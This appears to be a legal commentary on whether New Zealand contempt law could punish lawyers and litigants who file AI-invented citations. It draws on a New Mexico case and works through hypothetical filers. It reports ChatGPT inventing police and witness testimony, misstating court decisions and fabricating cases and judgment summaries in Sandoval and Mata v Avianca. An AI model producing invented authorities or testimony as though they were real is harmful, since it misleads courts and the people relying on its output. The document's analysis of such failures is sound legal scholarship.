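An American court has already held a lawyer in contempt over unchecked AI output. Scarcella (2026) reports in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* that the New Mexico Supreme Court fined Stephen Aarons on 9 September 2026 for failing to verify a brief he had prepared with ChatGPT. Aarons was appealing against his client's murder conviction in *State v Sandoval*.

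The brief contained testimony from four people who were not witnesses, two of them supposedly police officers. It also attributed false testimony to three others and misrepresented two of the court's decisions, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026). Aarons admitted he had not checked the facts or the law before signing. He had not told his client about the errors or the proceedings against him.

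The judges found him in direct contempt and ordered him to pay US$5,000 into a client protection fund. They also referred him to the state's Disciplinary Board and barred him from appearing before them until any disciplinary proceedings ended. They struck out all the briefs in the appeal and appointed a public defender for his client.

Aarons called it an honest mistake and told the court he had assumed ChatGPT would produce a "bulletproof summary of proceedings". The published accounts do not suggest that he knew the witnesses were invented. If he honestly believed the summary, the English test would not have allowed a finding of contempt for the brief. The New Mexico court therefore appears to have punished carelessness, made worse by his treatment of his client. It said he had shown a "lack of remorse and a lack of concern for his client".

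New Zealand judges could not simply adopt that result. The order is not a precedent even in New Mexico, and it depends on that state's category of direct contempt. Justia's *New Mexico Supreme Court Opinion Summaries* describes an earlier case in which a lawyer was guilty of direct contempt for refusing to proceed to trial, based on his conduct in the court's presence. The closest New Zealand equivalent was contempt in the face of the court, which Parliament abolished in 2019 and replaced with a wrong that has to be wilful. A New Zealand judge who treated a false filing as misconduct in front of the court could therefore not use the old power to punish it.

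New Mexico has also used contempt against lawyers who neglect their work. Justia's *2019 New Mexico Statutes* describes a lawyer who was in contempt for not filing a poor client's brief by a set date. In New Zealand, missing a court deadline would come under section 16 only if the lawyer knowingly breached a clear order without a reasonable excuse.

*Sandoval* is more useful as an example of what might make a case "serious". The client had been convicted of murder, the false material was about what witnesses had said, and the lawyer kept him uninformed. A New Zealand judge could consider similar facts after finding the necessary state of mind.

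### Four filers

Suppose a father without a lawyer asks a chatbot for cases about contact with his child. He doesn't know that chatbots invent cases, and he files three that don't exist. He wants the judge to accept them, but he believes they are real. Under the English test he is not in contempt, and he has not wilfully attempted to defeat justice. Ms Chen said she had acted in good faith. That was "beside the point" when she asked the Supreme Court to recall its judgment, but it would be central to a contempt case if the judge believed her.

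Suppose a judge tells someone that he has cited invented cases and reminds him to check his citations. A month later he files two more invented cases. Whether this is contempt depends largely on what he learned from the warning. If he learned only that chatbots sometimes invent cases, he may still believe these two are real, perhaps because he foolishly asked the chatbot to confirm them. That is worse than his first mistake and could well cost him money, but it doesn't prove he knew the cases were fake.

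If he refiles one of the original three cases after the judge has told him that it doesn't exist, he is in much more trouble. He could still say that he thought the judge had missed it, and a person convinced that the court is against him might mean it. Without such an explanation, a judge could infer that he knew the case was false. The applicant in *O'Driscoll* only had to pay increased costs. To make a finding of contempt, the court would have had to look more closely at what the applicant believed about each case.

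A lawyer who takes a case from an AI tool and never reads it is in much the same position as Mr Hussain. The lawyer has probably breached the conduct rules and should expect a referral to the Law Society, but an honest belief that the case was real would still be an answer to contempt. That belief becomes harder to accept as warnings accumulate. A litigation partner who had written a client newsletter about *Jones* could hardly claim not to know that AI invents cases. But knowing about the risk is different from knowing that a particular case is false, and a New Zealand court would have to decide whether deliberately ignoring the risk is enough for contempt.

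If the judge asks, "Have you read these cases?" and the lawyer falsely answers yes, the lawyer has deliberately lied to the court, even if they believed the citations were genuine.

The last lawyer searches for a case the night before filing, realises it was invented and leaves it in because the legal point is correct. This is the clearest contempt of the four, because the lawyer wants the judge to believe that a court has decided something when no court has. Ms Forey defended her own citations similarly, comparing them to a tin with the wrong label and the right product inside. The judges said that this "entirely misses the point".

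The same conduct probably breaches section 117(e), since the lawyer is deliberately trying to win by deceiving the judge. An attempt is enough, so it should not matter if the judge spots the fake citation or would have reached the same result without it. If a colleague agrees to leave the fake case in, section 116 may apply to both of them.

A filer can also learn after filing that a citation is false. The law centre's solicitor in *Ayinde* was on notice that the cases did not exist and responded badly. The English judges ruled out contempt because they had no reason to suspect that he had deliberately misled the court. A lawyer who actually knew that a filed case was fake and still relied on it at the hearing could not expect the same treatment.

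### Defying an order to verify

If reminders have not worked, a judge can make an order such as "By 4 pm on 20 March, the plaintiff must file a copy of every judgment cited in her submissions." If the plaintiff ignores the order, the other side can apply under section 16. The court then has to decide only whether she knowingly disobeyed the order, not what she believed about the cases.

Before finding someone in contempt for disobeying an order, the court must be satisfied that other ways of enforcing the order are inappropriate or have failed. It must then find beyond reasonable doubt that the order was clear and binding on that person, that the person knew its terms or had proper notice of them, and that the person knowingly failed to comply without a reasonable excuse. An order to "take more care with AI" would probably be too vague. The general statement in *Jones* that filers must ensure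 their authorities are genuine would probably be too vague as well, and it was part of the judges' reasons, not an order to any particular person.

A plaintiff who replies on time that she can't find two of the judgments may have a reasonable excuse, because nobody can file a judgment that does not exist. A well-drafted order would allow for this by requiring her to file each judgment or withdraw the citation.

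Section 10 applies if she wilfully disobeys a direction the judge gives during a hearing, such as not to rely on a particular case again. The judge can then have her removed or detained for the rest of the day. Any further punishment requires a written statement of what she did and a separate hearing.

A filer who is ordered to produce judgments can also make matters worse by returning to the chatbot. In *Mata v Avianca*, an American case that the English judges summarised in *Ayinde*, a court ordered a lawyer to produce the cases that nobody could find. He asked ChatGPT to summarise them and filed the result. The judge called its legal analysis "gibberish" and imposed a single US$5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm. In New Zealand, a filer who did this while still believing the cases were real might not have "knowingly" disobeyed the order. A filer who knew that the chatbot had written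 the judgments would have breached the order and put new false material before the court.
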